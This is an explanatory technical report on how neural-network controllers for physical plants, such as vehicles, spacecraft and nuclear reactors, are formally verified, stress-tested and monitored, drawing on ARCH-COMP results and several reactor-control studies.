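The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools that verify neural networks in a feedback loop. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems, some with several versions. The table shows a selection of the results from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

| Problem | Plant variables | Network | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
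| Keep a safe distance when the car ahead slows | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height and stays there | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 2.2 min and CORA in 6.9 min |
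| Same robot, trained on whole sets of states | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Cart balances a pole and settles within 8 s | 4 | Not stated | 10 s | CORA proved it in 3.8 min, for fewer starting states |
| Spacecraft keeps below a speed limit while docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No proof and no violation |

At least one tool reached a verdict for all the starting states in 21 of the problems' 23 versions, with 14 proofs and seven violations. Eight of the 23 are variants of one aircraft problem, which the tools simplified by assuming that the pilot always responds in a particular way, so the 21 verdicts are less impressive than they look. The starting sets can also be tiny. In the car problem, the following car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor's requirement for a starting range 100 times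 smaller than the original in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the volume.

The cart, one of the two unresolved cases, has a strict settling requirement. CORA proved that the cart meets it only when each of the four starting variables was limited to 40% of its original range, which leaves under 3% of the volume of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps, one every 0.02 seconds, make the computed set of possible states grow. They blame the failed docking proof on the speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with distance. Simulated dockings looked fine, but the computed set grew too large for a proof.

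The networks had at most five hidden layers and under 1,000 neurons. The set of solved cases hardly changed from 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. Results for the two robot controllers suggest that changing how a controller is trained can help more than improving the tools. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states, about 180 times faster.

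A proof can cover a much longer flight if engineers vary only a few quantities, as Evans and Armellin showed for spacecraft controllers. Their program represents all possible flights by a polynomial in the starting position, and splits the starting region whenever the polynomial becomes too inaccurate. In the first case, a network with five hidden layers of 32 neurons steered a spacecraft to a target within four hours. The program split a starting area of 110 by 300 metres into 35 parts and found 30 of them safe, covering 92.2% of the area. Every flight from those 30 parts met a combined limit based on a position error of 5 metres and a speed error of 0.01 metres per second. The other five parts may also contain safe starting positions, because the program's bounds tend to be too wide.

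The second network, with five layers of 64 neurons, controlled a flight from Earth to Mars that took about 1,100 days. Many of the starting region's 478 parts failed the limit on arrival speed, and even the smallest shift from the planned start in some directions put the spacecraft in one of these parts. Testing only the planned flight would not have revealed these failures. Evans and Armellin concede that the controller is arguably inadequate.

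Both analyses assume that the starting speed is known exactly and that there are no disturbances on the way. The program estimates the polynomial's remaining error by extrapolating from its known terms, so the result is weaker than a strict proof. Evans and Armellin report no computing times.

### When the controller steers by camera

All these networks take a handful of numbers as input, whereas a camera image contains thousands. Even for an image of 16 by 8 pixels, splitting each pixel's range in half would divide the input space into 2¹²⁸ cells. There is also no equation that gives the image a camera will take from a given position.

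Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, worked around this for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. They trained a second network to generate a plausible runway image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that account for other variation between images. They then joined the image generator to the controller to form one network with only a few inputs, which existing tools can analyse. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

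The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how well the generator reproduces the range of real images, but this is a statistical check on a collection of pictures. If the collection has no pictures of a wet runway at sunset, the generator may be unable to produce one, and the proof would then not cover that case.

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network misjudges the aircraft's position, measured on a representative set of images, and computes the probability that the aircraft goes wrong. This avoids modelling images, but the result is accurate only if the error rates in the table match those in operation. If the network errs on 1%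 of the test images but on 20% of images with glare, a calculation based on 1% will greatly underestimate the risk in glare.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof covers only the modelled plant and the stated disturbances, and the runway pictures are one example of this limit. Much of the out-of-distribution problem therefore becomes whether the assumptions hold. Engineers no longer have to wonder what the network will do at 309 °C, but they have to know that w never exceeds 0.5 and that the vessel follows its equation.

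This is still progress, because the assumptions don't have to list every fault. Suppose a fouled pipe halves the effect of each cooling command. While x is within 1.5, the command is at most 0.55, so the missing half is at most 0.275 and acts as an extra disturbance in the equation. If the ordinary disturbances are at most 0.225, the total stays within 0.5 and the proof still holds, even though nobody considered fouled pipes when writing it. A gain bound also doesn't require a list of every fault.

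Small details of the model can also change the result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools modelled a pendulum's controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and holding it in between, and all three proved that the controller meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, modelled the command as changing continuously and found a violation. If engineers speed up a controller's computer after the proof, they may need to repeat the proof.

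A more basic gap is that many verification programs reason about exact numbers, while a real network rounds at every step. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier editions of their competition, which tests networks by themselves, tolerated small rounding errors when checking a reported violation. One tool could therefore prove a property and another refute it, and both answers would count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but a result extremely close to the limit can still depend on the software and hardware that run the network. For the vessel, engineers could avoid most of this trouble by proving a limit of 319.9 °C instead of 320 °C.

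### Watching the assumptions at run time

Defenders of proof reply that a program can check the proof's assumptions while the plant runs. Teuber and colleagues use the ModelPlex method to derive such programs, called monitors, from the safety proof. The monitors compare the behaviour of both the controller and the plant with what the proof assumed.

For the vessel, the monitor can calculate the last disturbance from two successive readings and the command between them:

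w = x' − 0.9x − u.

If the result is larger than 0.5, the proof no longer applies and a backup controller takes over. Suppose a disturbance of 1.0 arrives when x is at its highest proved value of 1.5. The next reading is at most 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 2, or 310 °C. The backup takes over at that reading, so the network never acts on an input outside its verified range.

Unlike a novelty monitor, this check does not flag unfamiliar readings if the proof still holds. With the half-fouled pipe, it would raise no alarm until the combined effect passed 0.5.

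But the monitor detects a large disturbance only after it has acted, so the plant must still be in the region from which the backup can recover it. The monitor also relies on the readings, so it would miss a thermometer drift of 0.1 °C a minute, which changes the calculated w by only a few thousandths per step. For a camera, nobody has an equation like the one for w to show whether the proof covers the latest picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues added run-time guards based on an analysis of the network, which made their system safer, but such guards check the network's behaviour rather than the weather on the taxiway.

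## How are the requirements tested?

Tests can check the assumptions behind a proof, and they can also be used when a plant is too complicated for a proof. Zheng and colleagues warn that tests based mainly on a network's accuracy, the variety of its inputs or how many of its neurons they activate provide little evidence about the safety of the whole system. Tests should therefore run the controller and the plant together and score each response against the performance requirement.

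### A test plan for the vessel

The invented vessel's requirement covers sudden rises in heat input of up to 15%, at least five minutes apart. A test plan should cover this disturbance envelope, especially its edges, and then test disturbances outside it.

| What varies | Inside the envelope | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1, 5, 10, 14 and 15% extra heat | 16, 20, 30 and 40% |
| Speed | At once, or over 1, 10 or 60 seconds | Nothing, as every speed is covered |
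| Duration | 1 second, 10 seconds, 1 minute, 4 minutes, lasting | Nothing, as every duration is covered |
| Repetition and timing | Once, or twice with various gaps from 5 minutes up | Twice with every gap from 1 second to 5 minutes |
| Starting state | 297, 300 or 303 °C, with a clean pipe or one fouled by a tenth | 310 °C, or a pipe fouled by half |

Nine sizes, four speeds, five durations, ten patterns of repetition and six starting states give up to 10,800 combinations. If each run covers ten minutes and the simulator works 1,000 times faster than the real vessel, running all of them would take under two hours in the simulator and 75 days on the vessel.

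Tests need to vary the time between disturbances in small steps to find any critical gap, like the 1.2-second gap that the computers on Qantas flight 72 handled incorrectly.

The engineers next simulate sensor faults, in which the thermometer might stick, read 3 °C low, report five seconds late or send brief spikes. In these runs they must score the controller on the true temperature in the simulator, not on the thermometer reading. Otherwise, if the thermometer stuck at 300 °C, the controller would get a perfect score even while the vessel overheated.

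Finally, the engineers should hold back whole classes of transient from training. If they only set aside runs at random, the network may, for example, be tested on a 13% step after training on steps of 12% and 14%. Leaving every pump fault out of training and then testing on pump faults gives them some evidence of how the controller handles a kind of disturbance it was not trained on. However, the owner will want the final controller to train on pump faults too, and that controller will not be the one that passed the test. A reasonable compromise is to train several versions, each without a different class, and to keep one or two classes out of every version.

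### Searching for the worst disturbance

A grid of test cases can miss a bad combination that lies between its points. Falsification is a search for a disturbance that makes the controlled plant violate its requirement:

1. Engineers describe a disturbance by a few numbers, such as its size, ramp time, duration and the gap before it repeats.
2. A simulator runs the controller and plant through one such disturbance.
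3. A program computes the robustness value of the response.
4. An optimiser looks at all the scores so far and picks a disturbance that it expects to score lower.
5. The loop repeats until a score is negative or the simulations run out.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a test of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers set the throttle over 50 seconds and three set the brake. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a robustness value of about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and violates the requirement by 0.2. The optimiser can use the robustness value to tell that the first attempt was close, which it could not do with only a pass or fail result. Random sampling found no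 violation in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

Optimisers differ mainly in how they use past scores. An evolutionary method called CMA-ES draws a batch of disturbances, keeps the few that score lowest and draws the next batch around them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores, then tests the disturbance most likely to score low or the one whose predicted score is most uncertain. Yancosek and Baheri's program, BEACON, combines the two methods. It runs 20 simulations in one region, centres the next region on the five disturbances that scored lowest, and moves elsewhere if two regions in a row bring no improvement.

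On the neural network that levitates a magnet, BEACON had a violation rate of 87.5% with a limit of 200 simulations. CMA-ES reached 91.9% but used 1,157 simulations on average. Raising BEACON's limit to 500 did not improve its rate, which was 84.4%.

### Comparing the search programs

The ARCH-COMP competition compares proof tools and has a separate category for falsification. Each program in that category searches ten times for a violation of each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per search. Two of the plants have neural controllers, the levitated magnet and a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second.

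The table shows how many of ten searches succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful ones. The figures for ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo come from *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), and those for FReaK come from *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The last column gives results for the program by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, which uses a large language model to generate each disturbance. They limited it to 100 simulations. In all these searches, each team could choose the shape of the disturbance within broad rules.

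| Requirement | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet settles, tight tolerance | 10 (73) | 10 (367) | 10 (2) | 1 (97) |
| Magnet settles, looser tolerance | 9 (326) | 0 | 10 (31) | 0 |
| Magnet overshoots, then settles | 0 | 0 | 10 (192) | 10 (1) |
| Condenser pressure stays in range | 0 | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 |

Random sampling also broke the tight settling requirement in all ten searches. It needed 39 simulations on average, fewer than ForeSee or Ψ-TaLiRo, although Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because it shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a plant. Breaking the tight requirement is therefore little evidence of a program's quality. The looser tolerance is a better test, because that small change made violations much harder to find.

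The condenser's results show why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. In 2025, FReaK found a violation in all ten of its searches. It learns an approximate linear model of the controlled plant, calculates the worst disturbance for that model, and then tries that disturbance in the real simulator. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no program that tried the condenser that year found a violation. Someone who read only the 2026 results might wrongly conclude that the network meets its requirement.

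Even when a program called Part-X finds no violation, it estimates, with 95% confidence, what share of all permitted disturbances would violate the requirement. For the condenser, its upper limit was zero. FReaK may have used disturbance shapes that Part-X did not consider, so the two results may not strictly conflict. That explanation does not apply to a simulated F-16 that must avoid the ground, because only the aircraft's starting attitude varies. Part-X again gave an upper limit of zero, but Ψ-TaLiRo's other optimiser reported crashes in all ten searches, after an average of 123 simulations. The organisers could not check those crashes independently, and they declined to analyse Part-X's figures in depth. An owner should not rely on such estimates until somebody explains the discrepancy.

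The language model did best of all the programs on 14 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tried, and on six of them it succeeded with its first simulation every time. One of those six is the car's speed limit, where the answer can be guessed from the word "throttle". The model did badly on the condenser and on the magnet's settling requirements, perhaps because names like "reference" don't help in the same way. The limit of 100 simulations may also have hurt it. GLLMPro, another program that uses a language model, had the full 1,500 simulations and a prescribed disturbance shape in the 2026 competition. It found violations of both of the magnet's settling requirements in all ten searches, after 158 and 170 simulations on average.

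These averages leave out work done before the search. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that the most successful program in the 2019 competition needed only one simulation on some problems, but only after training. Another competitor, ATheNA, relies on hints that its developers wrote after studying each plant. Ten searches are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives a confidence interval with each success rate. It also excludes problems that random sampling solves more than half the time within 75 simulations.

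Khandait and colleagues name no winner, which the results support. Since the programs fail on different requirements, an owner should run several, including random sampling. Unlike an unsuccessful search, a violation is easy to confirm by running the same disturbance again, provided the engineers have saved the disturbance exactly. In the competition, a program exporting throttle settings rounded some that were just under the permitted limit of 61.2 degrees up to 61.2, and the organisers' checker rejected them.

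### The likeliest failure

A falsification program may return a disturbance so improbable that nobody would redesign the plant for it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. A second learning program acts as the environment, choosing a disturbance at every time step. It receives a higher reward for likely disturbances and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

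Suppose the vessel's heat input varies randomly each second, following a normal distribution. A disturbance of z standard deviations lowers the logarithm of a sequence's probability by z²/2. One shock of six standard deviations lowers it by 18, while eight shocks in a row of 1.5 standard deviations lower it by 8 × 1.125 = 9. The second sequence is therefore e⁹, or about 8,000, times as likely. If both sequences push the vessel past 320 °C, the engineers should fix the second failure first, even if the single shock gives a lower robustness value.

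In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Ritchie Lee, Ole Mengshoel and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. They searched for the most likely ways for two aircraft to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A variant of their method searches for cases where one system fails and another does not. Engineers could use it after retraining a network to find transients that the old version handled and the new one does not.

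The result is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. If real heat shocks come in clusters, treating each second as independent greatly underestimates the probability of eight shocks in a row.

### How likely a failure is

Importance sampling estimates a small failure probability without waiting for rare failures to turn up. Engineers deliberately draw many tests from the dangerous cases, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

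estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the failures.

Here n is the number of tests, p(x) is the probability of disturbance x in operation, and q(x) is its probability in the tests. Suppose one heat disturbance in 1,000 is larger than 15%, but the engineers draw half of their 1,000 tests from these. Each of these tests has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 40 of them fail and no other tests do, the estimate is 40 × 0.002/1,000, or one failure in 12,500 disturbances. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 tests would most likely have shown no failure.

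Ding Zhao, Henry Lam and colleagues (2016) used this method for simulated self-driving cars in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*. They used recordings of real traffic to build a statistical model of how human drivers cut in, then shifted the model towards dangerous cut-ins. They estimate that this made the evaluation 2,000 to 20,000 times faster, so that 1,000 simulated miles contain as many challenging cut-ins as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving.

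The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the engineers have misjudged which cases are dangerous. If the vessel's network also fails on a few small steps with an unusual rhythm, and the tests include hardly any of those steps, the estimate will probably omit these failures and still look precise. Running a falsification search first helps engineers decide which cases to oversample.

### How many tests are enough

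The figure of about 3,000 trials for showing that a controller fails in fewer than one transient in 1,000 comes from a short calculation. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of n independent tests without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), which gives n = 2,995.

2,995 tests without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. If one test fails and the engineers don't change the network, the owner needs about 4,740 tests in total.

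The 10,800 runs of the test plan don't count towards this total, because engineers chose them to cover the envelope evenly instead of drawing them at random from the mix of transients the plant will meet. Falsification runs don't count either, since each depends on the one before it.

Engineers can sometimes reuse old test results when the only change is how often each operating condition occurs. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, trained a network to move a simulated robot arm to a goal without touching a moving obstacle. They ran 100,000 tests, varying the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. The arm succeeded in 90.35% of tests, fell short of the goal without a collision in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%. They divided the tests into 1,000 cells of similar cases. To predict the failure rate when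 the conditions occur with different frequencies, they multiply each cell's failure rate by the cell's new probability and add up the results.

All the collisions happened with goals at least 38.47 inches away, out of a possible 50. If the arm received only goals under 30 inches away, the predicted collision rate would be zero. If its goals were spread evenly between 30 and 50 inches, the predicted rate would be 5.47% × 50/20, or about 13.7%.

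O'Brien and colleagues report accurate predictions for conditions quite different from the tests, but these conditions were all within the tested range of speeds, times and distances. The method gives no predictions for an obstacle that changes direction, because none of the cells contains one.

### From the simulator to the plant

Most of these tests run in a simulator, and the plant will differ from it. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues propose a way to apply simulator results to the plant in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022). They first replace the average robustness value with a risk measure that concentrates on bad cases, such as the conditional value-at-risk. At a 5% level, this measure is based on the average of the worst 5% of responses.

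Suppose one vessel controller has an average robustness value of +5 °C, but its worst 5% of responses average −2 °C. Another averages +3 °C overall and +1 °C in its worst 5%. The second controller is better by this risk measure, the average of the worst 5%, despite its lower overall average. Cleaveland and colleagues use such measures to choose between neural controllers. Because a finite set of tests can only estimate the risk, they calculate a pessimistic bound on it that holds with high probability.

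They then bound how much worse the risk can be on the real system, using the distance between its trajectories and the model's. For the vessel, if the true temperature never differs from the simulated one by more than 1.5 °C under the same disturbance, no margin in the requirement changes by more than 1.5 °C. The robustness value is built from the highest and lowest of these margins, so it can't change by more than that. The second controller's worst 5% could then average −0.5 °C on the plant, and the owner would need a more accurate simulator or a controller with a larger margin.

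The hard part is finding the 1.5 °C. For some well-behaved plants, engineers can derive it mathematically. For others, they have to compare recorded trajectories from both systems, and few recordings exist of the violent transients that matter.

### Real hardware

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. The controller runs on the computer that will control the plant, while a second computer simulates the vessel, sends it sensor signals and receives its valve commands. This exposes late signals, rounding, missed deadlines and unit mistakes, which a pure simulation leaves out.

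For example, the real thermometer's electronics might smooth the signal and delay it by three seconds. In a transient that heats the vessel by 0.8 °C per second, the controller would respond when the vessel was 2.4 °C hotter than in the simulation. A temperature that peaked at 316 °C in the simulation could then peak at about 318.4 °C, which would use up more than half of the margin below 320 °C.

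These tests run in real time, so the engineers can't repeat all 10,800 combinations. They might choose the 300 with the lowest robustness values, which would take 50 hours. The vessel is still simulated, so any error in the simulation's equations remains.

Trials on the plant should come in stages. At first, the learned controller only computes commands while the existing PID loop runs the plant. This reveals absurd commands but doesn't show how errors build up, because the controller's commands don't affect its next inputs. In the next stage, the controller might move the valve by at most 2% of its range around the PID loop's setting. The controller would take full control only after that, with small deliberate disturbances at first and a trip threshold lowered for the trial.

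At each stage, the engineers should compare the response with a prediction written beforehand. Suppose the simulator predicts peaks of 305 °C for a 5% step and 310 °C for a 10% step, and the vessel reaches 305.3 °C and 311.2 °C. Both responses easily pass the requirement, but the error grew from 0.3 °C to 1.2 °C when the step doubled. If it continues to grow with the square of the step, it will be 2.7 °C at 15%, and the vessel will peak at 318.7 °C instead of the predicted 316 °C. Nobody will deliberately subject a real vessel to a 40% step, so the evidence for the most violent transients still comes from simulation.

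### Testing the handover

A trip and a backup controller both take over in the middle of a transient, so tests that start from a steady 300 °C can miss the hardest cases. For each disturbance, the simulator should repeat the run once for every second at which the takeover could happen. The engineers can also have a falsification program search for the combination of disturbance and takeover time that produces the highest temperature after the takeover.

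A backup PID loop may move the valve abruptly when it takes over, because its integral term accumulates error while the loop runs in the background. Suppose the learned controller has held the vessel at 302 °C for 30 minutes, 2 °C from the backup loop's setpoint. The integral term will have reached 2 × 1,800 = 3,600 degree-seconds. If each degree-second adds 0.01% to the valve command, the valve will jump by 36% of its range at handover. Designers can prevent this by continually resetting the integral term to match the valve's actual position. A test will reveal a missing reset only if the backup loop runs in the background for a long time before the handover.

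The tests should also cover the return of control to the network, which may have missed several minutes of measurements. They should include takeovers triggered in every way the plant allows, such as by an alarm from the novelty monitor, a frozen computer or an operator pressing a button. Zheng and colleagues suggest also using the test results to set the monitor's thresholds. Those thresholds then need testing on transients that the engineers did not use to set them.

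A trip has to work whatever the controller does, so its tests should not assume the network is well trained. Engineers can replace the network in the simulator with a program that always gives the worst command, such as closing the cooling valve just as the trip begins.

They can also test the real shutdown at a harmless temperature. The trip calculation assumed that the heater is off after 5 seconds and that the rate of rise then falls by 0.2 °C per second every second. If the shutdown starts at 310 °C with the temperature rising by 0.5 °C per second, the vessel should peak at 313.1 °C. Suppose it reaches 314.1 °C instead, and the recording shows that the heater took 7 seconds to switch off. With that delay, the vessel would reach 330 + 14 + 10 = 354 °C in the fastest transient and be damaged. The shutdown would still have passed a test that only checked whether the heater switched off.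 Since every sudden shutdown stresses the walls, the owner should do only a few of these tests and record each one in detail.

### When the next transient is of a new kind

A controller that has passed 2,995 tests may still fail in the first transient of a new kind, because all those tests came from kinds that somebody had thought of. The held-back classes give some evidence about new kinds, but much less than the number of runs suggests. A controller that passes 500 runs in each of six held-back classes has passed 3,000 runs but has been tested on only six new kinds of transient.

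Suppose the six classes were a random sample of all the kinds that the plant could meet. With 95% confidence, the probability that the next new kind defeats the controller would be below

1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39.

To get this below 10%, the controller would have to pass 29 held-back classes. Even then, 10% would be optimistic, because the classes are not a random sample. Engineers can only hold back disturbances they can imagine and simulate, and those they cannot imagine may well be harder. A passed test therefore supports a claim only about the tested range of disturbances. Outside that range, the owner needs a trip or a backup controller whose protection does not depend on the network.

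Recordings from operation are the best source of disturbances that nobody imagined. Engineers have to work out the disturbance from the recorded temperatures rather than replay them to a new controller, because those temperatures also depended on what the old controller did. The monitor that checks a proof's assumptions does the same calculation. Suppose the vessel warmed from 300 to 305 °C in ten seconds, a rise of one unit in the proof's 5 °C units, even though the old controller's cooling took off 0.1 units. The disturbance was then 1.1 units, more than twice the 0.5 that the proof allowed. The engineers can apply the same disturbance in the simulator and see how the new controller responds.

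One recording can provide many tests. The engineers can make the disturbance a fifth larger, stretch it, repeat it after various gaps or combine it with a fouled pipe. They can also start a falsification search from the recorded disturbance. If the plant tripped during the recording, they have to guess how the disturbance would have continued. The recorder must also store readings often enough, because one reading a minute will miss a one-second spike.

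Once a recording is in the training data, the owner can no longer use it to test how the controller handles unfamiliar transients. The owner could therefore record how the current controller would have handled each new transient before adding the recording to the training data. Over the years, these results would show how often the controller handled new transients successfully.

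## What have learned controllers done in unfamiliar transients so far?

Researchers have tried learned controllers on reactors, tokamaks, a distillation column and a fighter aircraft, some simulated and some real. Most of these trials stayed close to the training conditions. The clearest exception is a simulation study in which researchers from the French reactor builder Framatome and Université Paris-Saclay kept one kind of transient out of training and then tested the controllers on it.

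### A simulated reactor meets its first reversal

A nuclear plant that follows demand raises and lowers its power during the day, and each change can shift power towards the top or bottom of the core. Engineers track this shift with the axial offset, the power in the upper half minus the power in the lower half, divided by the total. Operators correct it by adding boron, which absorbs neutrons, or by diluting the boron with water. In the study, the axial offset had to stay within 5 percentage points of a reference value at all times.

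A program called a nonlinear model predictive controller can already do this. It simulates the next 30 minutes and searches for the best boron commands, but one search can take up to a minute even on a workstation. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) therefore trained neural networks to imitate the controller by behaviour cloning, in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*. The training data were about 260 simulated runs of 48 hours each, and a round of DAgger brought the total to about 400.

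The researchers tested the networks on 500 new ordinary runs and on 175 runs in which the power target abruptly reversed during a power change. This can happen when the grid operator cancels a planned change at the last minute. Acting alone, the expert could keep the reactor within the limit in all 675 runs, so every failure by the networks was avoidable.

| | Ordinary transients | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
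| Runs within the limit, standard network alone | 94.2% | 10.2% |
| Runs within the limit, improved network alone | 97.4% | 24.8% |
| Runs within the limit, improved network with the expert as backup | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Steps at which the expert took over | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The improved network processes slow quantities, such as xenon and boron, separately from fast ones, such as the power in each part of the core. This helped, but the network still failed in three out of four reversals. The figures are averages over 20 networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The improved networks' success rates had a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points for ordinary transients and 11.5 for reversals. An owner would therefore have to test the particular network that will run the plant, because another trained the same way may do much better or worse.

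The backup works like the F-16's ground-collision system. At each step, a program simulates the network's proposed commands over the next 30 minutes and applies them only if the simulated reactor stays within the limit. Otherwise the expert takes over. With one step a minute, the expert took over about 45 times in an ordinary 48-hour run and about 90 times in a run with reversals. Takeovers only doubled, but the network's failure rate without the backup rose from under 3% to 75%, so a few bad decisions around each reversal were apparently enough to make a run fail.

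This is good evidence for a backup, but the backup was more than a trip threshold. It triggered when a predicted response violated the performance requirement, so somebody had to write that requirement first. The expert is also the slow program that the network was meant to replace, so the plant's computer must still be able to run it in time. The check used the same equations as the simulated reactor, so its predictions were more accurate than they would be for a real reactor.

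For each network, about two or three of the 175 reversals broke the limit even with the backup. Beja-Battais and colleagues could not compute the set of states from which the expert can recover, so the check may accept commands that are safe for 30 minutes but leave the expert unable to recover afterwards.

The tests also included reversals so severe that even the expert broke the limit. On their own, the networks exceeded the limit by 10 to 24 times as much as the expert did, depending on the design. With the backup, they did about as well as the expert. Few other studies measure how badly a controller fails in a transient that no controller could handle.

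An earlier version of the study shows how much the results depend on the choice of test set. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) reports that the best network stayed within the limit in 97.8% of 1,000 new 48-hour tests. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a strict out-of-distribution test, because the same program generated the training runs and the tests. A reader who took "unseen scenarios" to mean unfamiliar ones would have greatly overestimated how well the network would perform in a reversal.

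The earlier paper shows one failure of this kind. About 15 hours into a run, power was rising and suddenly had to fall, and the network failed to keep the axial offset above −5%. If that run came from the ordinary test set, the earlier study's run generator produced at least some reversals. The later study's researchers state that their training never included reversals.

The earlier results also confirm that accurate imitation does not ensure safe operation. The network that copied the expert most closely stayed within the limit in 95.3% of runs, and a slightly less accurate network did so more often.

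### Other simulated reactors

Lee and colleagues used a small language model with 360 million parameters to write commands for a simulated reactor's control rods. When they trained it on 100,000 examples, 92% of 2,000 test runs ended within 1% of the target power, and 97.4% ended within 5%. With only 1,000 training examples, 6% ended within 1%.

Every simulated run began from the same rod positions and normal operating conditions. The model gave only one command per run, so it could not have responded to a pump fault halfway through. The score counted only the power at the end of the run, so a large overshoot along the way would not have affected it. Lee and colleagues say their results do not cover abnormal operation or sensor faults.

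*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) tested a controller on load-following transients longer than those it was trained on. The controller turned the drums that regulate a simulated microreactor's power. In short scenarios like those in its training, it followed changes in demand more closely than a PID loop did. In 300-minute scenarios, where xenon has time to build up and absorb neutrons, the PID loop was more accurate, but the learned controller's error stayed within 1%. This is encouraging for a slow effect that feedback has time to correct, but it is little evidence of how the controller would handle a sudden fault.

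The University of New Mexico's Institute for Space and Nuclear Power Studies (ISNPS) put a controller trained by reinforcement learning onto a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer used to run industrial plants. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the learned controller started up a simulated sodium-cooled microreactor and set the control rods within 0.7% of their target positions. It had been trained on this start-up task.

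Some designs leave the fast response to conventional control. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to choose power targets and pump maintenance for a simulated salt-cooled reactor. A program called a reference governor changes any target that would break the limits on pump flow or temperature, and three PID loops then move the rods and adjust the pumps. The study includes a sudden shock to the plant, but uses it to test how well the reactor's computer model recalibrates itself. In such a design, the performance requirement for a fast transient would apply mainly to the PID loops.

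### The trials on Purdue's reactor

PUR-1 is a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* announced that a team had adjusted the reactor's power automatically from Idaho, about 2,000 kilometres away. According to the announcement, the team first used a conventional digital control loop and then added a reinforcement-learning model.

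So the second stage did involve a learned component, but how much of the control it did is less clear. The laboratory reports only that the learning model made the loop "further autonomous", so the model may have commanded the rod directly or merely adjusted the loop. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) says the model itself simulated the reactor's physics, whereas the laboratory says it ran in software that did. Neither account explains how the team trained the model.

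*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) reports that PUR-1's own control system sends data out through a one-way link and accepts no commands from the computer model. Commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which moves an auxiliary rod. This rod displaces water and changes the reactor's power slightly, while the reactor's own system still controls the three real control rods. Even a very bad command could therefore have had only a small effect, and the safety systems could still have shut the reactor down.

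The task was also limited to smoothing out small power fluctuations and keeping the reactor steady, so the trial did not test an unfamiliar transient. The announcement gives no peak deviation, recovery time or number of shutdowns. The trial does show that a learned program in one state can move a reactor's control rod in another, and that the effect appears in the reactor's measurements.

A related project at Purdue comes closer to one. In slides from March 2026, Chatzidakis (2026), PUR-1's associate director, describes a partly learned controller. Fixed rules first limit the possible actions. A trained neural network then forecasts the effect of each remaining action, and the program discards any action whose forecast breaks a safety limit. Handwritten scoring rules pick the best of the rest.

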